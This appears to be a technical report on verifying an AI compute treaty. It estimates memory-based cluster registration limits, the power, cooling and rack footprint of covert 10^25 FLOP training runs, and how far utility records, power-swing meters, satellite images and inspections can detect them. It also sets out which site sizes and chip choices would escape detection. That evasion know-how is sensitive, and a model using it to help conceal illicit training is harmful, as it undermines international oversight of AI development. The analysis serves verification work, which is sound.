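Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires parties to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that a party could get around this rule by spreading a run over many clusters that are each too small to register. The draft already forbids this, but inspectors who found one such cluster could not easily show that it belonged to a larger network.

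Each small cluster normally has to hold a full copy of the model, so MIRI proposes that parties also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for 80 billion parameters, not counting activations.

The table shows the largest cluster of each chip that a party could leave unregistered under each limit. The computing limit has two columns because the draft defines it in two ways, which give different results for the newest chips.

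| Chip | Under 15,840 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | Under 253,440 TPP, highest format | Under 1,280 GB | Limit reached first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 50 | 50 | 16 | Memory |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | Both together |
| H200 | 16 | 16 | 9 | Memory |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 6 | Memory |
| B300 | 7 | 4 | 4 | Memory, or both together by TPP |
| Rubin | 3 | 1 | 4 | Computing |

The new limit makes the most difference for the A100, which has a lot of memory for its speed. Fifty A100s hold 4,000 GB, enough for a model with 250 billion parameters, and the old rule did not require them to be registered. The limit also nearly halves the permitted number of H200s. It changes little for the B200 and nothing for Rubin, which reaches the computing limit first.

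Servers usually carry eight of these chips. Without the proposal, a party could leave six full servers of A100s or two of H200s unregistered in one cluster. The proposal lowers this to two servers of A100s or one of H200s. A full server of B200s, B300s or Rubins was already over the computing limit. The proposal therefore mainly closes a gap for older chips, but it also makes more legitimate owners register. For example, a university with 24 A100s would no longer be exempt.

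MIRI claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and makes a violator use five times as many clusters. The chip counts alone explain at most a threefold increase, for A100s. The rest may arise because smaller clusters train less efficiently, but MIRI's post summarises a forthcoming report and does not show the calculation. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales, so they are less certain than the chip counts.

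Optimisers that use less memory will weaken the limit. At 7 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB holds a model with about 183 billion parameters instead of 80 billion. A treaty body would have to review the limit as such methods are shown to work on larger models.

Specifying installed memory in the proposed definition would settle whether seven B200s exceed the limit. They do if each is counted at its installed 192 GB, but at the 180 GB that NVIDIA lists as available, they total 1,260 GB and fall just below it. The definition also says "accelerator memory", while MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory. The definition's term is safer because some AI cards, including the L40S, use a different kind of memory.

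A memory limit also supports other checks that rely on keeping groups of chips apart. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* warns that training methods which need little communication could make large runs possible despite slow connections between groups. A cap on each group's memory would still limit the size of the model the group could hold by itself.

### Memory speed and utilisation

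Chips also lose time when data arrives from memory too slowly. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe the standard way to estimate this, called the roofline model:

achievable speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. A B200 has a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, so it needs to do about 281 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 1,365 operations per byte, well above that threshold. Adding the same two tables takes only one operation for every six bytes, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

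Training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so slow memory delays it less than it delays a chatbot writing one token at a time. But the speed of normalising activations and updating parameters still depends on memory bandwidth. According to the chips' published specifications, 16-bit speed grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while bandwidth grew about fourfold. If a training step on an A100 spends 80% of its time on arithmetic and 20% on moving data, it would run 6.1 times as fast on a B200, rather than 7 times, and utilisation would fall from 40% to about 35%.

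Measurements suggest that the loss in utilisation between recent generations is small. In its Megatron Core tests, NVIDIA ran Qwen3-235B in BF16 on 256 H100s and on 256 GB200s. Speed per chip rose 2.3-fold, from 320 to 750 TFLOP/s, while peak speed rose 2.5-fold, so utilisation fell from 32% to 30%. The GB200s also had faster links between chips, which may have hidden some of the effect of memory.

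Shorter number formats speed up training less than the earlier estimates assumed, at least for mixture-of-experts models. On 256 GB200s, switching DeepSeek-V3 from BF16 to FP8 raised the speed from 857 to 1,048 TFLOP/s. That is a gain of 22%, compared with the 54% that the formula gives when 70% of the step benefits. Matrix multiplication takes up less than half of this model's running time, compared with about 70% for a large conventional model. Bandwidth explains only part of the smaller gain, and NVIDIA found that the servers' CPUs also could not send instructions to the GPUs fast enough. With a gain of 22%, a party would need about 1,170 B200s, rather than 930, to complete 10^25 FLOP in 90 days in FP8. A cautious verifier should still assume 930, because a violator can choose a model that benefits more from FP8.

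Rubin partly reverses the trend. NVIDIA lists its memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, 2.75 times the B200's, while its 16-bit speed is only 1.8 times as high. Peak FP4 training speed, however, rises almost fourfold, from 9 to 35 PFLOPS. Rubins may therefore come closer to their peak speed than B200s do when training at 16 bits, but fall further short of it in FP4.

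## Energy use and what electricity records can show

Newer chips use less electricity for a training run of a given size. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, a site that completes 10^25 FLOP in 90 days draws about 10 MW with A100s, 5 MW with H100s and 3 MW with B200s or Rubins. Rubins training in FP4 would need about 1.1 MW. Electricity records can help inspectors find a constant load of 10 MW, although many factories have similar loads. So many customers draw about 1 MW that the records are of little use at that level without other evidence.

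### From one chip to a whole site

The accelerators account for only about half of a server's rated power. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives a maximum of 1,000 W per B200, so the eight in a server can draw 8 kW. NVIDIA rates the complete server at 14.3 kW. The other 6.3 kW is for the ordinary processors, memory, network cards, fans and power-supply losses.

A site also needs power for cooling, for the network between servers and for its own electrical equipment. Operators express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. In NVIDIA's example of a 100 MW site, 20 MW goes to facility overhead, which gives a PUE of 1.25. NVIDIA assumes 1.1 in a scenario for Rubin sites with efficient liquid cooling. A factor of 1.2 is a reasonable middle value, so

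site load = chips × server power per chip × 1.2

The H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, which is 1,275 W per chip, or 1,530 W with overhead. The 3,250 H100s that complete 10^25 FLOP in 90 days therefore draw about 5.0 MW.

NVIDIA's example deducts another 10 MW for losses in the racks and 10 MW for failures, restarts and saving copies of the model. Adding these to the formula would count them twice, because a server's rating already covers losses in its power supplies and time lost to failures already lowers utilisation.

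Published rules of thumb leave out some of these steps. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each, which covers the servers' rated power but not cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. With the overhead factor included, the rated load would be about 1.5 kW each.

### Rated power and measured power

A server's power rating is a maximum, and servers usually draw less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured a server with eight H100s. Its median draw was 7.92 kW, 22% below the rating, while it trained a model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. A stress test of the GPUs and CPUs together reached only 8.48 kW. At the measured training power, the H100 site would draw 3.9 MW instead of 5.0 MW.

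The measurement covers a single server, which never had to wait for data from other servers. Chips in a large cluster spend some time waiting, so their average power draw could be even lower. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that one busy A100 draws about 370 W, close to its 400 W rating, but this figure excludes the rest of the server.

Rubin's power draw is less certain because the available figures describe different equipment. Scan's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8* lists about 24 kW for a server with eight Rubins, or 3.0 kW per chip. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives about 225 kW for a rack of eight such servers, or 3.5 kW per chip. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 Rubins at a maximum of 227 kW, or 3.2 kW per chip.

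NVIDIA also specifies a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kW per chip including cooling. The site can hold this many because software moves unused power between racks, so the operator doesn't have to reserve the maximum for each one. NVIDIA cautions that training leaves less power to share than inference, the everyday use of a finished model. For a training site, 2.5 kW per chip is therefore a low estimate, and 3.6 kW, based on the 24 kW server plus overhead, is a high one.

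### Energy per operation

The energy per operation is a chip's share of the site load divided by the speed it sustains in training. The table uses rated server power, a 20% overhead and 40% utilisation at 16 bits. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Chip | Rated power of an eight-chip server (kW) | Site load per chip (W) | Energy per operation (pJ) | Measured power in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
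| A100 | 6.5 (NVIDIA) | 975 | 7.8 | About 370 W, chip only (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) |
| H100 | 10.2 (Latif and colleagues) | 1,530 | 3.9 | 7.92 kW per server (Latif and colleagues) |
| B200 | 14.3 (NVIDIA) | 2,150 | 2.4 | None found |
| Rubin | About 24 (Scan) | 3,600 | 2.3 | None found |

From the A100 to Rubin, the site load per chip rises 3.7-fold, but 16-bit speed rises 12.8-fold. Each operation therefore takes less than a third as much energy. The energy per operation determines how much power a covert run draws, because

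site load = FLOP × energy per operation ÷ run time

A Rubin draws more power than an A100, but the violator needs far fewer Rubins. The higher power per chip would matter on its own only if the number of chips were fixed. Replacing 1,000 A100s with 1,000 Rubins, for instance, would increase the load from about 1 MW to 3.6 MW.

The formula also shows how a quick response helps detection. If the violator has to finish in 30 days instead of 90, its site draws three times as much power, though the total energy stays about the same.

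The table shows almost no improvement in energy per 16-bit operation from the B200 to Rubin. If Rubin servers draw 3.5 kW per chip instead of 3.0, a 16-bit operation takes slightly more energy on a Rubin than on a B200. At NVIDIA's low figure of 2.5 kW including cooling, it takes about a third less than on a B200. But that figure relies on power management that can also raise the number of B200s a site supports, so comparing it with the B200's full rating would be unfair.

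Energy efficiency figures for chips alone are much higher than the efficiency of a whole site during a training run. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, lists the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt in a 16-bit format. This is the chip's peak speed divided by its 700 W rating, so it leaves out the power used by cooling and the rest of the server, and it assumes full speed when the run reaches only 40% of peak. An analyst who used the figure unadjusted would expect the H100 site to draw 0.9 MW instead of 5 MW.

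Based on the table's figures, the 16-bit efficiency of NVIDIA's chips improved by about 23% a year between the A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, well below Rahman's trend of 40% a year. Scher and Thiergart cite a faster trend of about 60% a year. NVIDIA's chips keep up with Rahman's trend only if each generation uses its shortest number format, which gives an improvement of about 44% a year.

Some training runs save much less energy on newer chips than the ratings suggest. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) compares training the same weather-forecasting model on four A100s and on four H100s. The run took 120.7 kWh on the A100s and 115.6 kWh on the H100s, a saving of only 4%, although the H100s finished in a quarter less time. Based on the table, the saving should have been about half. The H100s averaged no more than about 270 W each, far below their rating, so the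 software probably didn't keep them fully busy.

Using 16 H100s instead of four, with the same amount of data per training step, made the run 3.3 times as fast but raised its energy use by 26%.

Latif and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained an image classifier on the same server with two different batch sizes (the number of images processed per step). Raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 images increased the server's median power draw from 4.68 to 6.26 kW, but it cut training time from 27 hours to 5 and used a quarter of the energy. A badly optimised covert run would therefore use more electricity in total than estimated here, even if its servers drew less power at any moment.

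### The load of a 10^25 FLOP run

The next table applies the rated figures to the minimum stocks for a 90-day run. It assumes that servers draw the same power in every number format. As before, 70% of each training step benefits from shorter numbers.

| Chip and format | Chips | Site load (MW) | Total energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16 bits | 10,300 | 10.0 | 21.7 |
| H100, 16 bits | 3,250 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
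| H100, FP8 | 2,110 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| B200, 16 bits | 1,430 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| B200, FP8 | 930 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| B200, FP4 | 680 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Rubin, 16 bits | 800 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 370 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 300 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The FP8 row for the B200 uses the dense rate of 4.5 PFLOPS per chip, from the second figure in NVIDIA's server datasheet. The only FP8 figure on NVIDIA's product page includes sparsity, and using it would lower the estimated load to 1.5 MW.

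The Rubin rows use the dense training rates that NVIDIA now lists, 17.5 PFLOPS in FP8 and 35 in FP4. At the lower estimate of 2.5 kW per chip, the FP4 site would draw about 0.75 MW.

The load is proportional to the size of the run. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would draw 1 MW on A100s and about 0.11 MW on Rubins in FP4. A frontier-sized run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP would draw about 125 MW on H100s at 16 bits, but still 27 MW on Rubins in FP4. Electricity records are therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit near the current frontier than one at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

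### What utility records can distinguish

Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than at night. Data centres draw a high, nearly constant load, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe how an analyst could search utility records for this pattern. The same pattern occurs at cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. Large hospitals and university campuses can have similar loads.

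Koopmanschap and Barten take their number of data centres from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which estimates with 70% confidence that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite the same study for a figure of about 500. The study probably missed some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use. It also predates much of the recent construction boom, so today's number is almost certainly higher.

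Other industries add many more candidates. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW per site, well above the load of any 10^25 FLOP run in the table.

| Site load | Example of a 90-day run | Data centres worldwide above that load (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10^25 FLOP on A100s, 16 bits | 335 to 1,325 |
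| 1 MW | 10^25 FLOP on Rubins, FP4 | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 0.1 MW | 10^24 FLOP on Rubins, FP4 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The range for 1 MW is wide because Pilz and Heim did not count sites of that size, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only place the number between the estimates for larger and smaller sites. At 0.1 MW, data centres are also hard to distinguish from ordinary medium-sized businesses, which number in the millions. Satellite images, the usual way to check a suspicious load, become unreliable below about 10 MW.

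Records can still shorten the list of places to inspect. If inspectors could match 95% of these data centres to declared sites or other known uses, they would have at most 66 sites above 10 MW left to visit. An inspectorate could manage that number, but up to 1,500 sites would be left above 0.1 MW.

The timing of a load is another clue. Latif and colleagues measured an idle H100 server drawing 1.86 kW, less than a quarter of its training power. A site with 3,250 H100s would go from about 0.9 MW to 3.9 MW when a run began and drop back when it ended. A smelter or a hospital is unlikely to add 3 MW for three months and then stop. A legitimate data centre might, so inspectors would still need to ask its owner why.

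All this depends on getting the records. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that utilities cooperate, but a government hiding a training run could prevent that. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data through espionage instead, or placing devices that measure activity on the grid. They note that economists have used electricity consumption to check China's reported economic growth. National totals are enough for that, but they are far too coarse to reveal a load of a few megawatts.

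Grid data also leave out sites that generate their own power. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so even a large covert data centre might not need the grid. They propose monitoring off-grid generation as well, which would mean looking for the power plant rather than the data centre.

Inspectors can install a trusted meter at a declared site, but total energy is a poor measure of how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, inspectors using power readings from A100s could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machines' declared capacity, though additional checks could cut this to about 6%.

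### The power swings of a training run

A fast power meter can reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. In most large runs, all the chips compute at the same time, then exchange gradients before starting the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models this cycle as repeating about once a second. The chips compute for 55–80% of each cycle, and their power falls by about 30% while they exchange data. At a 5 MW site, the load would swing by roughly 1 MW in each cycle.

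Ordinary billing records can't show these swings, because utility meters usually store one total for every 15 minutes or longer. The study's detection method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With a suitable meter, it identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, but it found only a third with one reading a second.

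The method wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run, which would mean about three false alarms per site per day. Combining the readings over a whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without such a run. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 1,000 innocent sites for a day could expect to investigate one or two by mistake.

These results come from simulated data centres. The model of training draws on published measurements, but its developers could not test it against the power records of large sites, which companies keep private. The model of inference is the study's own, and nobody has checked it against real measurements. In a test on one A100, power varied by only a few watts out of 370, but this does not settle whether the simulations are accurate, because a single chip has no others to wait for.

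Even a reliable detector would only pick up regular cycles in power use, which also occur in some scientific software and in inference on large batches of requests. A small training run that the agreement permits can also produce the same pattern as a forbidden one. Some operators smooth their load to protect the grid, so inspectors at those sites would need a meter closer to the chips to see the pattern.

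The power swings could still help inspectors identify sites when utility records aren't enough. The machines in a cryptocurrency mine don't need to exchange results after every step, so a mine should not show a strong one-second cycle in its power draw. If a supposed mine did show one, inspectors would have good reason to ask for access.

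## Rack density, liquid cooling and what can be seen from outside

A training run on newer chips fits into far fewer racks and a smaller building. At 16 bits, 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 320 racks of A100s, 100 of H100s, 20 of B200s or 12 of Rubins. The site's load falls from about 10 MW to 3 MW, and the best public evidence suggests that satellite images reliably reveal data centres only above roughly 10 MW. The newest racks need specialised cooling and power equipment, which gives investigators another lead, but a small site needs very little of this equipment.

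### Power per rack

A rack is a steel frame that holds servers, switches and power supplies. Four A100 servers, each rated at 6.5 kW, draw at most 26 kW in one rack. In NVIDIA's reference design for the H100, a rack of four servers draws more than 40 kW. Many buildings cannot remove that much heat with air alone. NVIDIA says the practical maximum for an air-cooled hall is two H100 servers per rack, unless the hall was designed for more. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* explains that operators with too little cooling have to spread their servers over more racks and floor space.

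Liquid carries away much more heat than the same volume of air, so liquid-cooled chips can sit closer together. Supermicro (2025), a server maker, fits 32 eight-GPU servers into eight air-cooled racks or four liquid-cooled ones. NVIDIA has since designed racks around liquid cooling. The GB200 NVL72 holds 72 B200s. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* puts its power draw at about 120 kW, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts it at up to 130 kW. Lenovo Press lists 135 kW for the rack's successor, the GB300 NVL72, with peaks of 155 kW. The Rubin version has the same number of chips and draws up to 227 kW.

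| System | Chips per rack | Rack power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 servers, four per rack | 32 | 26 |
| H100 servers, four per rack | 32 | More than 40 |
| B300 servers, four per rack | 32 | About 56 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120–130 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 227 |

Dell has announced a denser rack that holds up to 144 Rubins and supports more than 300 kW, according to Converge Digest's *Dell Unveils Vera Rubin Rack Supporting 144 GPUs*. In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a 600 kW rack called Kyber for the second half of 2027 (quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*). The version that NVIDIA showed in 2026 appeared to hold only half as many chips, and Lockwood could not tell whether its power had also halved, to 300 kW.

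### The path of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 3 MW site has to remove about 3 MW of heat. In a GB200 rack, liquid flows through vertical pipes called manifolds and then through cold plates, which are hollow metal blocks attached to the processors. Fans cool the remaining parts. According to Lenovo Press, liquid removes about 90% of the heat in the GB300 and air removes about 10%. *NVIDIA's Rubin servers ditch fans for liquid cooling* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Rubin racks have no fans.

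The warm liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate water loop that runs through the building. That water carries the heat outdoors, where a cooling tower can remove it by evaporating water, a chiller by refrigeration, or a dry cooler by blowing outside air across the pipes, as in a car's radiator.

The choice of cooling equipment depends on how cold the water must be when it enters the racks. Outside air at 35°C cannot cool water to 20°C, so a system that requires 20°C water needs a chiller on hot days. Rubin racks accept water at 45°C, which is warmer than the outside air almost everywhere, and NVIDIA says they can run on dry coolers. An analyst who looks only for chillers and cooling towers could overlook a Rubin site, but the site still has to release its heat, and its dry coolers would also be outdoors.

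### Parts and suppliers that investigators can trace

The new racks contain parts that few other buildings need. The parts list in GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* includes four 110 kW power shelves, a 5,000-amp copper bar that distributes the current, and cable cartridges that link the chips. The cooling water has to meet an industry standard for purity. A GB200 rack weighs 1.36 tonnes. If it covers the same 0.72 square metres as GIGABYTE's Rubin rack, it puts a load of 1.9 tonnes per square metre on the floor, several times what engineers usually allow for in an office.

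Future racks will be even more unusual. Above about 200 kW, the 54-volt supply in current racks needs too much space and copper, so NVIDIA plans to switch to 800 volts. According to ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, operators of racks above 400 kW increasingly rely on specialist firms that assemble and test each rack before delivery. Investigators could ask those firms for delivery records.

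However, the equipment orders for a small site are small. Twelve Rubin racks need 48 power shelves and three coolant distribution units, assuming each unit has the 1,350 kW capacity of the larger model GIGABYTE lists for GB200 racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a standard package of 1,152 Rubins for a 5 MW site, which is the smallest on offer and exceeds the 800 chips the run requires. More than 80 companies supply parts or systems for NVIDIA's rack design, and investigators would need records from many of them to notice one extra order.

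Supply records are also incomplete evidence about new chips. NVIDIA's reference design puts B300 servers in standard racks with ordinary power supplies, and Supermicro (2025) sells a cooling unit for GB200 racks that needs no water from the building. Inspectors therefore cannot rule out recent chips in a building that lacks the specialised equipment. These records do not help with A100s, which need none of that equipment, but a site with 320 racks of A100s is much easier to see.

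### Evidence from satellite images

The 10 MW figure comes mainly from a 2025 program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the two 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition could become unreliable anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

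They also give a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1 MW, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets.

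| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate load at 1 kW each | Visible cooling equipment | Chance of detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers common on other buildings | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Very low |

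Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that others cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state conceals it, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

The limits in the table will shift as chips improve, because cooling equipment depends on power, not computing speed. By the rated figures used earlier, 10,000 H100s draw about 15 MW with cooling. Rubins that match their total 16-bit speed draw about 9 MW, and Rubins that match their estimated training speed, with each chip using its best format, draw about 5 MW. A verifier should therefore express the limit of satellite detection in megawatts and recalculate the number of chips for each generation.

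Two case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* show what analysts can learn once they know where to look. One covers a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images confirmed that work had begun by October 2024, when Khazna announced the project. In April 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The visible steelwork neared completion only in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

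The other site is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which can hold 200,000 GPUs. The analyst inferred from the size of a new substation that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched the local utility's figures. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, while the site's published capacity was 300 MW. Photographs from an aeroplane also showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for 15.

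Both sites were many times larger than a 10 MW data centre, and the analyst already knew their locations. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone can find even very large data centres from scratch, because many look like warehouses or other industrial buildings. Clymer's test may therefore make a nationwide search look easier than it is. A perfect score on real data centres also does not show that a search program can avoid flagging thousands of other buildings by mistake.

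Epoch AI has located sites that hold about 15% of the world's leading AI chips by combining images with permits, company documents and news reports. It set out to find only large sites, and it acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it could miss many below 100 MW. Government agencies have better images and other sources, but they would be looking for much smaller sites.

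Analysts have more time to detect the construction of a data centre than to detect a training run. The Federation of American Scientists says that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, six to ten times as long as a 90-day run. Analysts can use archived images to check when a suspicious building appeared, and images of an unfinished hall can show where the racks will stand. Dense racks make this method less effective, because a dozen could fit inside an existing building with only modest changes outside.

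Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the country's airspace and their pictures also show only the outside. Thermal satellites may help more, because they detect heat from cooling equipment of any type. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims they show when a data centre starts operating. Its newest satellite has a resolution of 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be enough to show useful details of buildings. Neither organisation gives test results for sites of a few megawatts.

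### One run on either side of the limit

The next table compares the load of a 10^25 FLOP run with the results of Clymer's test. It uses rated power because engineers size cooling equipment for the maximum load.

| Chips and format | Racks | Site load (MW) | Closest evidence from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16 bits | 322 | 10.0 | Found every site above 10 MW |
| H100, 16 bits | 102 | 5.0 | No site of similar size |
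| B200, 16 bits | 20 | 3.1 | Missed a 3.2 MW site |
| Rubin, 16 bits | 12 | 2.9 | Missed a 3.2 MW site |
| Rubin, FP4 | 5 | 1.1 | Missed a 1.2 MW site |

The same run is at the edge of reliable detection with A100s but falls in a range that nobody tested with H100s. If the site uses B200s or Rubins, a verifier should assume that analysts will probably not find it in satellite images.

A site would need more power if the run were larger or the other parties could respond faster. At 10^26 FLOP, every site in the table exceeds the 10 MW limit, though one using Rubins in FP4 would draw only about 11 MW. If the other parties can respond to a 10^25 FLOP run within 30 days, an H100 site would have to draw 15 MW to finish in time, which would probably make it visible. B200 and 16-bit Rubin sites would draw about 9 MW, still slightly below the limit.

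Below the limit, the verifier has to rely more on people. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible, and estimate that a programme could be ready in less than a year. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people, which leaves fewer potential informants.

### What inspectors could see on site

Once inside, inspectors can quickly identify a dense AI cluster. Manifolds, cold plates and heavy power connections distinguish a liquid-cooled rack from ordinary office servers, and counting the racks gives a first estimate of the number of chips. Twelve full Rubin racks, for example, hold 864 chips.

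Inspectors can also measure how much heat the cooling water carries away:

heat in kW = 4.2 × flow in litres per second × temperature rise in °C

A Rubin rack at its full 227 kW needs about 5.4 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10°C. Suppose an operator declares five such racks, which can produce at most 1.1 MW of heat, but the building's water carries away 2.7 MW. Inspectors would then have good reason to look for about seven more racks. This check works best for Rubin, because all the heat enters the liquid, while for a GB300 rack it would miss about a tenth of the heat.

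Heat measurements show that chips are working, but not whether they are training a forbidden model. Fast power readings could help, but Rubin racks have built-in capacitors that smooth the rack's power draw, so the meter may have to go inside the rack.

If the owner refuses entry, nearby instruments can still provide some evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, even underground. The sensors have to be close to the building, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion about a particular site but not to search a whole country.

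*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a graduated response to ambiguous evidence like this. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand a temporary halt to work there or impose partial penalties. Each step uses part of the warning window. If the owner takes three weeks to answer the first request, almost a quarter of the 90 days is gone.

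## How much longer training takes on Chinese accelerators

If all chips run at 40% utilisation, a 16-bit training run takes 24% longer on Huawei's Ascend 910Cs than on the same number of H100s, and 2.8 times as long as on B200s. Huawei has reported 30% utilisation for a large run. At that rate, a party would need about 5,400 910Cs to complete 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is less than half a percent of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei will probably produce in 2026. Slower chips give a verifier more time to respond, but outsiders know much less about how many Ascend chips exist than about how many Nvidia chips do.

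### Shipped chips and announced chips

The 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, joins two processor dies in one package. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives its 16-bit speed as up to 800 TFLOP/s. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gave 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 chips, which works out to a similar 781 TFLOP/s per chip. The 910C has no circuits for FP8 or FP4.

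The Ascend 950 followed in 2026, in two versions with the same processor dies. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' prompts and for recommendation systems, and the 950DT, which has faster memory, for training and for generating text. Both reach 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP4. Xu gave no 16-bit speed, but it is probably about half the FP8 speed, or 500 TFLOP/s, which would make the 950 slower at 16 bits than the 910C, which reaches 800 TFLOP/s. The size of the dies supports this estimate. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, or about 60% of the earlier area, and 60% of the 910C's speed is 480 TFLOP/s.

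| Chip | Status in late 2026 | 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | FP8 (TFLOP/s) | FP4 (TFLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | Shipped | About 400 (estimate) | None | None | 64 GB |
| 910C | Shipped | Up to 800 | None | None | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | Shipped | About 500 (estimate) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | First shipments | About 500 (estimate) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |
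| 960DT | Announced for early 2027 | About 1,000 (estimate) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s |
| 970 | Announced for 2028 | About 2,000 (estimate) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 288 GB, 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | Announced for 2029 | About 3,600 (estimate) | 7,200 | 28,000 | 384 GB, 38.4 TB/s |

The 910B estimate assumes the chip has half the 910C's speed and half its memory. The other estimates use half the FP8 speed.

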